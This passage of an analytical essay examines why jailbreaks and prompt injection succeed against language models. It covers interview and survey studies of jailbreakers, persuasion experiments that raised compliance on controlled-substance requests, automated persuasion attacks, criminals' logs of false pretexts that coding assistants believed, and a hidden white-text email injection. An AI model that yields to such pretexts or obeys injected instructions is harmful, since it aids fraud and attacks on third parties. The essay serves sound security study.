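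Some participants also acted out of concern. One wanted to show Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and everyone else that Altman did not have these systems under control. Another wanted developers to understand that there were applications they should not build at all while prompt injection had no fix. Others had professional reasons or hoped to turn the activity into a job, including one who said he wanted somebody to hire him to do it. Recognition was another motive. A participant who had ChatGPT rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales* estimated that 100,000 people had seen the result. A former improvisational comedian saw the whole cycle of performing, publishing and answering the audience as play.

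Several participants were unimpressed by the failures that made headlines. One argued that getting a private chatbot to say something rude is not a big deal if nobody else sees it. He worried more about bots that strangers could trick into insulting other people on social media. Participants also repeatedly brought up misinformation and automated hacking.

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) surveyed roughly 900 chatbot users, a larger group than the interviewees, on whether they had ever tried to jailbreak a chatbot, and why. Three reasons were about equally common: entertainment (13.4 per cent of all users), exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits (14.2 per cent) and getting specific information (13.2 per cent). Users could give more than one reason. The first two match the fun and curiosity described in the interviews,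 but the third was not among the interviewees' main motives. This suggests that many ordinary users jailbreak a chatbot to get an answer it has refused to give, and they may have little interest in the technique itself.

### How an attack takes shape

Apart from the professionals, most participants spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. They seldom began with a plan. Inie and colleagues compare the process to the philosopher Donald Schön's idea of reflection-in-action, in which experienced practitioners try something, watch what happens and adjust, often before they can state a rule.

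Someone who wants the garden shop's system prompt, for example, might notice that the chatbot refuses to reveal its "instructions" but explains what it can help with. He drops the word and asks which subjects it avoids. If it answers, he has gained a piece of the prompt and some evidence that the word triggered the refusal. His next message tests that guess. One participant said that much of the skill was in quickly judging which technique would work, based on a feel for what the model could and could not do.

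The same paper uses the term "wicked problems", which planners apply to tasks with no definite set of solutions and no clear stopping point. An attacker stops when the output seems good enough, which can be hard to judge. According to heise online's *New LLM jailbreak*, a psychologist named Bölling got Claude to quote sources on a dangerous subject. The sources existed, but Claude seemed to have made up the quotations. An attacker who didn't know the subject could easily have counted this as a complete success.

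Some useful knowledge comes from personal experience rather than from computing or practice with models. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) had people try to draw out a model's prejudices against groups they belonged to. One participant, whose prompts concerned graduates of South Korea's regional universities, kept returning to a template at first, then spent a long time working out how to use personal experience more indirectly. Others built prompts on discrimination they had met or feared, such as a parent disparaging a tutor after an interview. Participants most often gave the model a devil's persona, which worked 70.3 per cent of the time. Setting up a context and gradually intensifying the conversation each worked every time, but participants used them less, so they apparently did not yet know which approach worked best.

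Attackers also borrow ideas from each other. One professional team interviewed by Inie and colleagues had an academic framework for attacking older kinds of machine learning. It helped little when the output was text instead of a number, so the team started over and did what people on Twitter had been doing for months. Attackers shared ideas on Reddit, Discord, Slack and even TikTok, mostly as screenshots. One participant compared the group chats to improvised theatre, in which people build on someone else's odd idea.

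More recent data suggest that chat communities remain important. *PrompTrend* (2025) collected jailbreaks from several platforms and found that 42.9 per cent first appeared on Discord. Attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 2.1 per cent for Reddit and 1.3 per cent for the code-sharing site GitHub, so a prompt from any of these sites will nearly always fail. The paper suggests that conversational platforms naturally produce psychological attacks, to which Claude models are especially vulnerable, but this is a guess about the cause, and the differences between platforms are small.

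Copying prompts has also become easy enough to need no skill. In 2023 a website called Jailbreak Chat listed ready-made prompts and let visitors vote on them. Some ended in a blank where users typed their own request. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used the votes to trace how one prompt after another went viral that year. To simulate traffic, the paper assumed that novices choose popular prompts and experienced users follow the newest attacks. If this plausible assumption is right, the people who write the prompts and those who know when to abandon them have some claim to a craft, but both groups are probably a minority of the people who jailbreak.

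Knowing when to abandon a prompt matters because prompts are fragile. Within the two months of interviews, participants saw developers block one approach after another from week to week, yet they remained confident. A member of one red team, asked whether any model would misbehave eventually, could not think of a time when they had failed. Few attackers could now say the same about the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal ready-made attack.

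### What it costs the attacker

Imagining what a malicious person would type, and then typing it, can be hard on the tester. Inie and colleagues interviewed a man who was testing a model meant for counselling. He told it about his problems, "nothing crazy", and it suggested that he kill himself. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who tested models for harmful output, wrote in the Boston Globe in January 2024 that the work takes a deep emotional toll, and that they expected to remember one violent image for far too long.

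In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) call this work "interactional labor". A red teamer plays a malicious person, works out what harm that person could do, gets the model to produce the material, records it and starts again. Unlike a content moderator, who looks at terrible things other people have made, the red teamer has helped to make them. To test whether a model will write racist propaganda, for instance, a red teamer may have to adopt the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist. Pendse and colleagues compare parts of the job to the work of actors, mental health professionals, conflict photographers and content moderators, who have all had to find ways to cope.

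Pendse and colleagues are most concerned with moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's deepest moral beliefs. They cite interviews by Zhang and colleagues in which red teamers reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness. Knowing that they are talking to software may not protect red teamers from this harm. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner, although they knew she was not real.

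The experiment supports the point only partly. The stress was weaker when the learner communicated by text alone, as most chatbots do, and a racing heart during a session is much less serious than lasting illness. Pendse and colleagues also draw on studies of soldiers who had killed and of slaughterhouse workers, but their victims were real. There is less evidence about red teamers themselves, and it is mixed. Those surveyed by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, feelings differed from person to person and changed during a session. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects, and nobody seems yet to have established how common serious distress is.

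Participants in the shock experiment knew they were hurting nobody, but some researchers no longer assume that language models cannot be hurt. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment. The two were reliably correlated in some systems, but Tagliabue and Dung remained uncertain whether they had measured welfare, or whether the models had any. An attacker who thinks a model might have welfare could feel uneasy about how the attack affects the model, as well as about the output.

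This work adds to the craft view by suggesting that, if a good attack depends on imagining oneself as a hateful or predatory person, the skill it takes may also be what makes the work hurt. Working conditions matter too. The volunteers of 2022 chose their own targets, posted the results and laughed about them with friends. Companies encourage or require many paid red teamers to keep their findings confidential, which keeps them from sharing the work with friends in that way.

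*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* lists possible safeguards, including warnings about content, regular breaks, checks on mood and the right to decline a topic. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which describes a tool that builds attacks around invented characters, offers another. Practitioners who used the tool felt that writing about a character in the third person, rather than as "I", put some distance between them and the material. The paper treats this as a promising direction for design, but whether it protects anyone over months of work is still unknown.

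### How far the interviews reach

People who publish their attacks under their own names are poor guides to criminals. Inie and colleagues accept that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal, and reply that they were studying the open practice. That is fair, but it limits what the five traits can describe. Criminals probably use similar techniques, but they may lack the hobbyists' playfulness and generosity. A fraudster may find the work tedious, and he has no reason to share his attacks, since developers learn what to block from published ones.

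Of the 28 participants, 24 also described themselves as male. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and four agreed to an interview. Citing earlier research, the researchers suggest that women may be less drawn to open-ended tinkering with technology, but they leave the question open. The 2025 survey gives this some support. According to its summary, only slightly more men than women jailbreak, but its figures for each motive show a wider gap. About 19 per cent of the men had done it for entertainment, compared with 5.5 per cent of the women, for whom fun was the least common reason. Recruiting through the most talkative people on Twitter and Discord may therefore have exaggerated a real difference, and would tend to miss women who jailbreak a chatbot once to get an answer and never mention it.

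The researchers were also close to their subject. They invited one interviewee to help analyse the transcripts because they valued his knowledge. An insider can notice things an outsider would miss but is also more likely to share the group's good opinion of itself.

They defend the method by saying that grounded theory is used to find the range of what people do, not how many people do each thing. If one person attacks models in a certain way, it can be done that way. This defence works well for the catalogue of techniques, but less well for a sentence such as "red teaming is non-malicious", which sounds like a finding about everyone who does it.

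### Whether the skill amounts to a craft

Even a representative sample might have shown a hobby rather than a craft. Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or results, though many thought they should. One kept notes in several apps, and another described a jumbled mess. There were no public standards for storing or comparing attacks. One participant rejected the word "toolbox" because people know what a tool does, and said he had something more like a pile of powders and potions.

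*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than normal conversations on several measures. This was true even in communities devoted to jailbreaking, and it did not change over time. The paper contrasts the result with the common assumption that a jailbreak differs from an ordinary request as robbing a bank differs from making a withdrawal. The result is a further reason to doubt that attackers are building up a body of expert technique, which one might expect to make their messages more complex.

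However, this result shows little about the attackers' skill, because the complexity of a text is a poor measure of the skill behind it. A joke that works is no more complex than one that falls flat, and the attacker who killed off the gatekeeper needed only a sentence or two once he had seen the opening. The result does count against the idea of an arms race in which attacks must become ever more elaborate.

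Shared methods have also begun to appear since the interviews. Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety* is by a writer who had built a red team at Google and taught a course called Red Teaming 101 at Cornell Tech. For *Organization Matters* (2025), researchers asked industry and academic red teamers about their typical working day, a question that would have seemed strange to most people in the field three years earlier. Courses and job titles show that people believe the skill can be taught. Comparing students before and after a course, on models they had not seen, would give better evidence of whether it can be.

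Inie and colleagues call the activity artisanship, on a par with design, even though it lacks a formal method. They argue that it depends on tacit knowledge that would be lost if people reduced it to an automated process. Many crafts began that way, with masters who could show an apprentice what to do long before anyone wrote it down. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the craft view hard to refute, because the lack of a written method then counts as a sign of tacit knowledge.

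It is less clear that the knowledge is new. Bölling came to the subject as a psychologist. He knows that a language model processes his messages through billions of numerical parameters and has no psyche, yet he found its reactions similar to people's under the same kind of pressure. He suspects that models learned from books, videos and recorded conversations how people behave when someone persuades or manipulates them. If he is right, a skilled attacker's knowledge is mostly knowledge of people, which confidence tricksters had long before chatbots existed.

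## The view that it is social engineering aimed at machines

Suppose a social engineer phones a new employee at a garden shop and tells her that he works at head office, that the tills will lock in ten minutes and that he needs her password to prevent it. He can succeed without understanding the tills if she defers to head office and has no time to check. On the social engineering view, a customer who sends the shop's chatbot a forged notice from management is playing the same trick, with the chatbot in the employee's place.

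Researchers have several lists of what makes these tricks work on people. Many of these lists draw on the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose book *Influence* sets out principles of persuasion such as authority, scarcity and reciprocity. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes how Ferreira and colleagues combined his principles with a study of scams and a list of psychological triggers to produce five principles of their own. Some of what scammers exploit, such as greed, has no obvious counterpart in a chatbot, which has no use for money. But appeals to authority and false deadlines are made of words, so anyone can type them to a model.

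The most direct tests of whether social engineering works on language models come from a group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, with Cialdini as a co-author. The group describes the models as "parahuman", meaning that they respond to social pressure much as people do, although they have no experience or understanding of their own.

### The 2025 pilot

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make a restricted substance, both of which it usually refused to do. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, identifies the substance as lidocaine, a regulated anaesthetic. For each of seven principles from Cialdini's work, Meincke and colleagues wrote a persuasive prompt and a control that differed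 from it as little as possible.

To test authority, for example, the user said that someone had assured him the model would help. The model insulted him in 72 per cent of conversations when he named Andrew Ng, a well-known AI developer, and in 32 per cent when he named Jim Smith, who knew nothing about AI. To test scarcity, the user gave the model either sixty seconds or an infinite amount of time to help, and the deadline raised the rate from 13 to 85 per cent. To test commitment, he first asked for a milder insult, "bozo". After using it, the model called him a jerk every time, compared with 19 per cent of the time when he asked outright.

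Compliance rose from 33.4 to 72.1 per cent across both requests and all seven principles, according to figures the group gave later. Dolan reports that the same pattern held in a further 98,000 conversations with other insults and compounds.

The control for social proof, the tendency to do what others do, points to a complication. The user said that he had asked other language models to call him names for a study. In the persuasive version he said that 92 per cent of them had complied, and in the control only 8 per cent. The model insulted him in 96 per cent of the persuasive conversations and 90 per cent of the controls, although it seldom complied with the bare request. The mention of a study and the assurance that he didn't mind seem to have raised compliance far more than social proof did.

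### The 2026 study

GPT-4o mini answers without first working through intermediate steps. Newer models often do work through such steps, which might help them detect manipulation. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment on three models with this reasoning switched on: OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three are smaller, cheaper models in their families.

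This time every request asked for help making a controlled substance. The researchers started from US lists of controlled drugs and regulated chemicals, grouped the candidates by type and tried each one on the models without any persuasion. They then picked six for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, including a steroid, an opioid and a stimulant. They tested three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt, with 500 conversations for every combination, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

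Newer models often give part of an answer, so the researchers used three grades instead of two. A refusal counted as no compliance, a reply that named the chemicals but left out quantities or temperatures as partial compliance, and a reply that gave a substantial method with those details as full compliance. Another model did the grading, and two people checked a sample, which Dolan puts at 70 conversations. Their grades correlated with the model's at about 0.73, which is good agreement for a task of this kind, though some individual grades must be wrong. Nobody in the study tried the recipes.

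The models complied in 35.3 per cent of control conversations and 51.3 per cent of those that used persuasion. Dolan describes this as compliance "in some capacity", so the figures may include conversations that didn't produce a full recipe. The table breaks the result down by principle, with 18,000 conversations per row, half of them controls. The odds ratios are calculated from the rounded percentages.

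| Principle | What the persuasive version changed | Control | With persuasion | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Marie Curie asks, instead of a stranger standing near her | 25% | 35% | 1.6 |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related question | 47% | 83% | 5.5 |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 19% | 26% | 1.5 |
| Reciprocity | The user has copied out notes for the model by hand, instead of photographing them | 24% | 31% | 1.4 |
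| Scarcity | A request in computer format includes a countdown to a restart | 54% | 63% | 1.5 |
| Social proof | The user adds that students commonly look into the question | 57% | 76% | 2.4 |
| Unity | The model's "sister" asks, instead of a stranger | 23% | 45% | 2.7 |

Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19 of them. Compliance also rose for every substance, whether the models had discussed it fairly often without persuasion, as with the precursor chemical, or less often, as with the opioid.

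An odds ratio makes it easier to compare rows with different baseline compliance rates. The odds of compliance are the probability that the model complies divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). For commitment, the odds were 0.47/0.53, or about 0.89, in the controls and 0.83/0.17, or about 4.9, with persuasion. Dividing 4.9 by 0.89 gives an odds ratio of 5.5. For authority, the odds rose from 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, to 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, which gives an odds ratio of 1.6.

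The model's probability of complying rose by a factor of about 1.8 for commitment and 1.4 for authority. An odds ratio of 5.5 does not mean that the model was 5.5 times as likely to comply, which would be impossible from a starting point of 47 per cent. Over the whole study the odds ratio was 1.9, so Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, slightly overstated the result when it wrote that persuasion more than doubled the odds. The pilot's odds ratio was about 5.2.

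The effects also vary widely around the averages. In one of the tests behind the unity row, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a question about a steroid in 6 per cent of conversations when it came from a woman the model had "never seen before", and in 66 per cent when it came from "your sister". That is an odds ratio of about 30, against 2.7 for unity as a whole. Other combinations of model and request must have shown much smaller effects, so a tester who started with this one would overestimate how well appeals to family work in general.

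### Whether the models were persuaded

The experiment shows that small changes in social wording can change what these models do. The claim that they respond the way people do is stronger, and how well the experiment supports it depends on several features of the design.

Choosing substances for which the models sometimes complied and sometimes refused was a sensible way to detect an effect, since a model that always does one or the other shows no change to measure. But the rise of 16 points therefore applies to borderline requests. If the odds ratio of 1.9 also held for a request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time, persuasion would raise that rate to about 1.9 per cent, but it is unknown whether the ratio holds for such requests.

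Compliance also varied widely among the controls, from 19 per cent for liking to 57 per cent for social proof, although they all asked the same models about the same substances. That 38-point gap between supposedly neutral prompts is larger than the effect of any of the principles. The control for commitment was just the plain question, and it succeeded 47 per cent of the time. That was more often than the persuasive prompts for unity, which succeeded 45 per cent of the time, and those for authority, liking and reciprocity, which succeeded between 26 and 35 per cent of the time.

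This doesn't invalidate the researchers' intended comparison. Both versions of the authority prompt included Marie Curie and differed only in who spoke, so her fame alone can't explain the difference. But it weakens their practical lesson that a malicious user needs only well-known persuasion tactics. Only three of the seven tactics (commitment, social proof and scarcity) beat the plain question.

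Meincke and colleagues warn against using the table to rank the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the principle. They also tested only English. For scarcity, a plain deadline had worked on GPT-4o mini, but Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance plummeted when newer models detected a tactic. They therefore buried a countdown in a long list of dull technical details. Under the liking condition, the intermediate reasoning sometimes included a remark that the user was trying to flatter the model.

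People also become harder to persuade once they notice the attempt, so this reaction fits the parahuman account. It would equally fit a model that learned in training that flattery and false deadlines often accompany requests it should refuse. And if researchers have to look for wordings that escape notice, their results are better evidence of what carefully chosen appeals can do than of what an average manipulator would achieve.

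Commitment had the largest effect and is also the hardest to interpret. The persuasive version contained an earlier question and a full answer to it, while the control contained neither. Psychologists explain the foot-in-the-door effect in people by their wish to be consistent with what they have already agreed to. A language model continues the text it is given, which here included an example of a chemistry question answered helpfully, so it may have copied the pattern without anything like a commitment. The first answer also established a subject and a tone that would make a second answer more likely.

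A different control could separate these explanations. The garden shop's owner, for example, could compare two ways of getting her chatbot to write the forbidden word "slug". In one, the bot itself has just written "snail". In the other, the customer pastes in a conversation in which another shop's bot wrote "snail". Both give the bot an example to imitate, but only the first gives it an earlier answer of its own to be consistent with. If both worked equally well, there would be little reason to attribute the effect to commitment. The general finding would hold either way, because the average rise in the Wharton study is still about 12 points, down from 16, without the commitment row.

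The results for unity and authority are also hard to interpret, because a question from a sister or a famous chemist may be better evidence of an innocent purpose than the same question from a stranger. A model that inferred an innocent purpose on those grounds would be making the mistake of accepting a false story. People likewise defer to experts partly because experts are often right. The experiment can't distinguish yielding to pressure from making a reasonable guess based on false information, although the two call for different remedies.

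Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that a model was more likely to do something if it read that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. This supports the researchers' account more specifically, because if models merely went along with any reported majority, both surveys should have worked. The difference makes sense if models learned the habit from writing by and about people.

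The group favours this explanation, though it says it doesn't know exactly why persuasion works. In the text used to train models, people repeatedly defer to experts, return favours and treat relatives more kindly than strangers. The model learns which responses tend to follow which cues. Later, people rate its answers and prefer the polite and cooperative ones, which may reinforce the same habits. Meincke and colleagues add that the weakness seems to lie beneath explicit reasoning, since persuasion still worked with reasoning switched on. They didn't test the models with reasoning switched off, so they can't say how much protection it gave.

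The drop from a 39-point rise in the pilot to a 16-point rise in the later study can't settle that either, because the researchers changed the models, the requests, the grading and much of the wording between the two. They believe newer models are harder to persuade, which is probably right, but they acknowledge that an easier request in the pilot could account for part of the difference.

The word "parahuman" also implies a comparison with people that the study did not test. All 126,000 conversations were with models, and the evidence about people came from decades of earlier experiments, most of which concerned ordinary favours and purchases. Giving a group of pharmacists the same questions, from the same imaginary people, such as a stranger or a sister, would show whether people and models give way to the same appeals and by similar amounts. Until someone runs that test, the evidence supports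 only a general resemblance, in that the cues that sway people often sway models in the same direction.

### Building an attack out of psychology

The Wharton group used persuasion to learn about models, while other researchers have built it into automated attacks designed to succeed as often as possible. *How Johnny can persuade LLMs to jailbreak them*, a 2024 paper by Zeng and colleagues, is the usual starting point. It compiled 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology and used them to rewrite forbidden requests. The techniques range from logical argument and expert endorsement to favours, rumours and threats of social punishment. The models it tested are now several generations old, but researchers still use its list and compare newer attacks with its method.

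Liu and Lin (2025) argue in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems* that such persuasion is too generic because it treats every model alike. Their attack starts with a personality test. A program asks the target harmless questions, such as how it would handle a quarrel between two colleagues, and another model scores the answers from 1 to 5 on the five traits psychologists commonly use: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The program picks the trait furthest from the midpoint of 3 and looks up the tactic that worked best against it in an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played eleven personalities. For a very agreeable model, the tactic might be peer pressure or intimidation by an authority. An attacking model then plans a conversation around the tactic and adjusts it as the target replies.

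Liu and Lin tried this on 100 harmful requests against five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, and it succeeded between 78 and 97 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Of the four other attacks they tested, the persuasion method of Zeng and colleagues came closest, at 72 to 91 per cent. The average gap between the two is uncertain. The paper reports averages of 88.1 per cent for Liu and Lin's method and 87.4 per cent for Zeng's, but its figures for the individual models average 89.9 and 85.7. By either calculation, Zeng's method succeeded nearly as often without any personality test.

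Liu and Lin removed parts of their attack to show that the personality test contributes to its success. The success rate fell from 88 per cent to 73 without the planning and to about 53 without the personality test. The last figure is oddly low, because in the same paper, against the same kinds of personality, the generic persuasion of Zeng and colleagues succeeded at least 68 per cent of the time on all three models tested. The version without the test was apparently unpersuasive, which makes it a poor baseline for measuring what tailoring adds. A better comparison would remove only the psychology and keep the length of the conversation and the skill of the writing the same.

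Liu and Lin go further and claim that their attack corrupts the model's internal state. After the attack, they gave the model ethical dilemmas and scored its answers for signs such as self-doubt and confusion. DeepSeek-V3 scored 3.45 out of 5 for self-doubt, compared with 0.51 after an attack that searches for effective prompts without using psychology. But the scores measure only text, and a model that has just spent several turns discussing its own unreliability will tend to keep writing that way. The scores show that the conversation influenced later answers, but they can't show that anything inside the model resembles a person losing confidence.

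*PsychJail*, the trained attacker that chooses a new tactic after each reply, makes it easier to examine what the psychology contributes. It uses the same list of 40 techniques. Before each message, it must write down whether the target seems to have recognized the last tactic as persuasion, because a theory from consumer research holds that a tactic becomes less effective once it is recognized. It then names its next tactic and writes the message. The target receives only the message.

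The researchers tested *PsychJail* on four small open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and compared it with ten other methods, but not with Zeng and colleagues' method. *PsychJail* succeeded on 87.3 per cent of requests on average, compared with 63.6 per cent for the best method that sends a single message. TROJail, a rival that also learns from whole conversations but has no list of persuasion tactics, succeeded on 86.2 per cent, so nearly all of the advantage over single messages can be achieved without explicit psychology.

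The number of turns may not explain it either. *PsychJail* had up to five turns, but between 63 and 71 per cent of all requests, depending on the target, succeeded with the opening message. The two leading methods both trained at length against a live target, and that may be the reason they lead. The paper credits its own persuasion theory because success fell by about 5 points when the training no longer required the written analysis. None of the versions it compared removed the list of 40 tactics, which would have been a more direct test.

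The attacker's choice of tactics is perhaps more informative than its success rate. It could use any of 40 tactics, but against every target it came to rely on two, storytelling and logical argument. It never used 13 of them, including reciprocity and scarcity of supply. Tactics based on commitment or a relationship accounted for about 8 per cent of the successes against Mistral-7B and at most 2.5 per cent against the other three models. The paper notes that this reflects the attacker's preferences and doesn't prove that the models would resist the neglected tactics. Still, an attacker rewarded only for success made little use of several of the pressures that interest social psychologists. Stories and plausible arguments can also persuade people, but they don't depend on the listener wanting to be liked or to return a favour.

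The labels seem to be accurate. Two other models checked 2,000 of the attacker's messages and agreed in about 86 per cent of cases that the message used the tactic on its label. The paper also suggests personalities for its four targets, such as a "rationalist" that gives in to argument but not to emotional appeals, but marks these as conjecture.

Scores from different papers can't be compared to show which kind of attack is best. Both papers tested a multi-turn attack they call CoA, which succeeded 73 per cent of the time in Liu and Lin's tests and about 6 per cent of the time in *PsychJail*'s. The two papers used different targets and judges, and *PsychJail* counted a reply as harmful only when its judging model was at least 90 per cent sure. All the targets in both papers are weaker or older than the leading models of 2026, so neither paper provides much evidence about those.

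### False pretexts in criminals' logs

Records of criminals' prompts suggest that they seldom try anything elaborate. Coding assistants that run on a user's own computer leave logs of the prompts there. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, described a large collection of these logs in *Keep going bro, you've got this*. They came from people using tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini for attacks, fraud and finding software flaws. The group found no sophisticated encoding or technically clever tricks. Usually the user claimed to be allowed to do something, and the model complied.

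In social engineering, a pretext is a false story that makes a request look proper. In one of the most common pretexts in these logs, users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack, and in many cases no model asked for proof. Others said they were taking part in a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its products, or in a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into machines set up for the purpose. Both activities are legal and common, and a developer who trained a model to refuse to help with them would lose many honest customers.

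One man wanted software for flooding websites with traffic until they fail. He told the model that he was testing the protection on his home network. The model asked some questions about the target, then wrote the tools. Later messages suggested that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, an unlikely number for a home network. The model then objected repeatedly, and he insisted that the televisions were his own virtual machines, but he already had the basic tools. This is much like a shop assistant reading a password to a man who claims to be from head office and growing suspicious only afterwards.

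Another user was sending messages about an "account update" to tens of millions of addresses in the name of Tubely, an old social networking site. The model objected that people whose details came from an unrelated shopping company had no account to update, and it called the plan close to phishing. When he argued about the law, the model gave some ground but kept its main objection. It then dropped that objection entirely because of one unverified claim, that he had once had about 50 million people on Tubely. It also supplied an explanation he had not thought of, that the names of other companies on the data files were just internal labels, although his own descriptions of the files elsewhere contradicted this.

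That sequence resembles a confidence trick, in which victims often explain away the details that don't fit. We can infer little about the cause from this resemblance, since a model trained to continue a text coherently would also tend to reconcile the file names with the new claim. But it does show that the attacker needed to be good at lying plausibly rather than at programming. Cisco Talos judged him a competent mail operator with fairly weak software skills.

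Pretexts of this sort differ from most of the principles in the Wharton study. A true claim of ownership would make many of these requests legitimate, and the model's error was accepting the claim without proof. Praise or a countdown gives the model no better reason to help, so complying because of them is a mistake even if the praise is deserved and the deadline is real. The logs contain much more evidence that models believed lies than that emotional pressure worked. Because "social engineering" covers both, the view is easy to support and somewhat vague.

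Some attackers assign a role to the model instead of claiming one themselves. Google Cloud reported that a group it tracks as UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in low-level software. The group then used the invented scenario to look for flaws in equipment such as TP-Link network devices. Hobbyists used the same persona technique in 2022. It has only a loose parallel in fraud against people, because a caller can't normally assign the victim a new identity.

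The logs also contain methods that rely little on persuasion. Some users split a job across sessions and files so that no single request looked dangerous. The builders of a platform called Hephaestus described its tasks with neutral verbs, so that the prompts contained nothing that would prompt a refusal. In another case, a French-speaking operator used AI to build tools that scanned 9,180 internet-facing machines and collected passwords and source code from 54 systems, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos recovered no conversation in that case, only a list of 121 kinds of command approved in advance and the files he had written to direct the model, which look more like configuration than persuasion.

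These cases come from people careless enough to leave their logs behind, and because we see only the successes, we can't tell how often the same claims fail. They do show that people who meant harm succeeded with simple lies on current products, which no laboratory study can establish. They also show a limit on what resisting persuasion can achieve. When one model refused, the user switched to an uncensored one that did the work without objection.

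IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* likens the problem to training employees to resist social engineering, and suggests that it may be harder with a bot. The comparison is useful partly because it shows where the two cases differ. The assistant at the garden shop can ring head office before she gives out a password, but the chatbot can check a claim only if someone has connected it to a source that would expose the lie, such as a register of website owners. Otherwise it has to judge the story by how plausible it sounds, and the attacker can write it to sound plausible.

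A human assistant also remembers earlier calls. If the same man has called nine times that morning with nine different emergencies, she will probably hang up on the tenth call. A chatbot that starts each conversation afresh has no record of earlier attempts unless the software around it keeps one. Without that record, an attacker can keep trying new stories until one works.

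## The view that it is a software security flaw

Many security engineers attribute prompt attacks to how the software is built. Trusted instructions and strangers' text reach the model through one channel, and the model has no dependable way to tell them apart. Persuasive wording may affect which attacks succeed, but the design makes them possible. Simon Willison holds this view, and OWASP likewise lists prompt injection as a vulnerability of applications. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they will follow such instructions from anyone whose text reaches them.

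### From an inbox to an action

Suppose the owner of the garden shop has an AI assistant that can read her email and send replies. A stranger writes to ask about hostas. Under his signature, in white text on a white background, he adds a sentence asking any AI assistant that handles the message to reply with the shop's opening hours. Sharing the hours does no harm, since they are posted on the shop door, but if the assistant sends them, he will learn that it follows instructions from strangers.

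The owner sees only the question about hostas. The next morning she asks the assistant to summarize her new messages. The model responds with a *tool call*, text in a fixed format that names an action, here fetching unread mail. Ordinary software recognizes the format, fetches the messages and adds their text to the stream. This step usually removes the colour of the letters, so the model receives the white sentence in the same form as the rest.

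The model then continues the text. The owner's request makes a summary likely, and the stranger's sentence raises the chance of a reply to him. If the model produces a tool call to send the opening hours, the software sends them from the owner's account. The call looks the same whether her words or his led to it. She may still get her summary and not notice that anything was sent.

Willison's own example uses the same steps for a malicious purpose. An attacker sends an email asking the assistant to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them.

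Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested the reading stage in a laboratory. He set criteria for success in advance, then ran ordinary emails and emails with hidden text through a single summarizer. The hidden text hijacked the summarizer every time. Because the summarizer had no protection and Gibney's employer, Forcepoint, sells protection, the result is best read as showing that this route of attack exists. In tests by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections rarely worked against OpenAI's protected models.

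### How a database blocks the equivalent attack

The shop's website also lets customers look up an order by surname. If the site is open to SQL injection, a visitor can type a quotation mark, which ends the surname, and then a fragment of SQL that widens the search to all customers. The fragment reaches the database in the same string as the site's own command, so the database returns everyone's orders.

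A *parameterized query* prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. The command has a placeholder where the surname will go:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database first works out what this command will do, which is to search one table and compare one column with one value. It then puts the visitor's text in place of the question mark. Nothing he types can change the command, because the database has already analysed it. If he tries the same trick, the database looks for a customer whose surname contains a quotation mark and some SQL, and finds nobody.

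A language model never reaches such a point. It computes p(next token | s, u, d), where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the owner's request and *d* the stranger's email, so any word in *d* can change the result. The only certain way to remove the email's influence is to leave the email out, but then the model can't summarize it.

Ideally, the model's actions would depend only on the information in an email, never on the requests in it. A database can compare two surnames without interpreting them, but a model has to interpret an email to summarize it, and ordinary sentences often contain both information and a request. "Please confirm by Friday" is both an instruction and something the owner needs to know. Sometimes she will want the assistant to follow instructions in an email, as when she tells it to do whatever her accountant has asked.

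### The confused deputy

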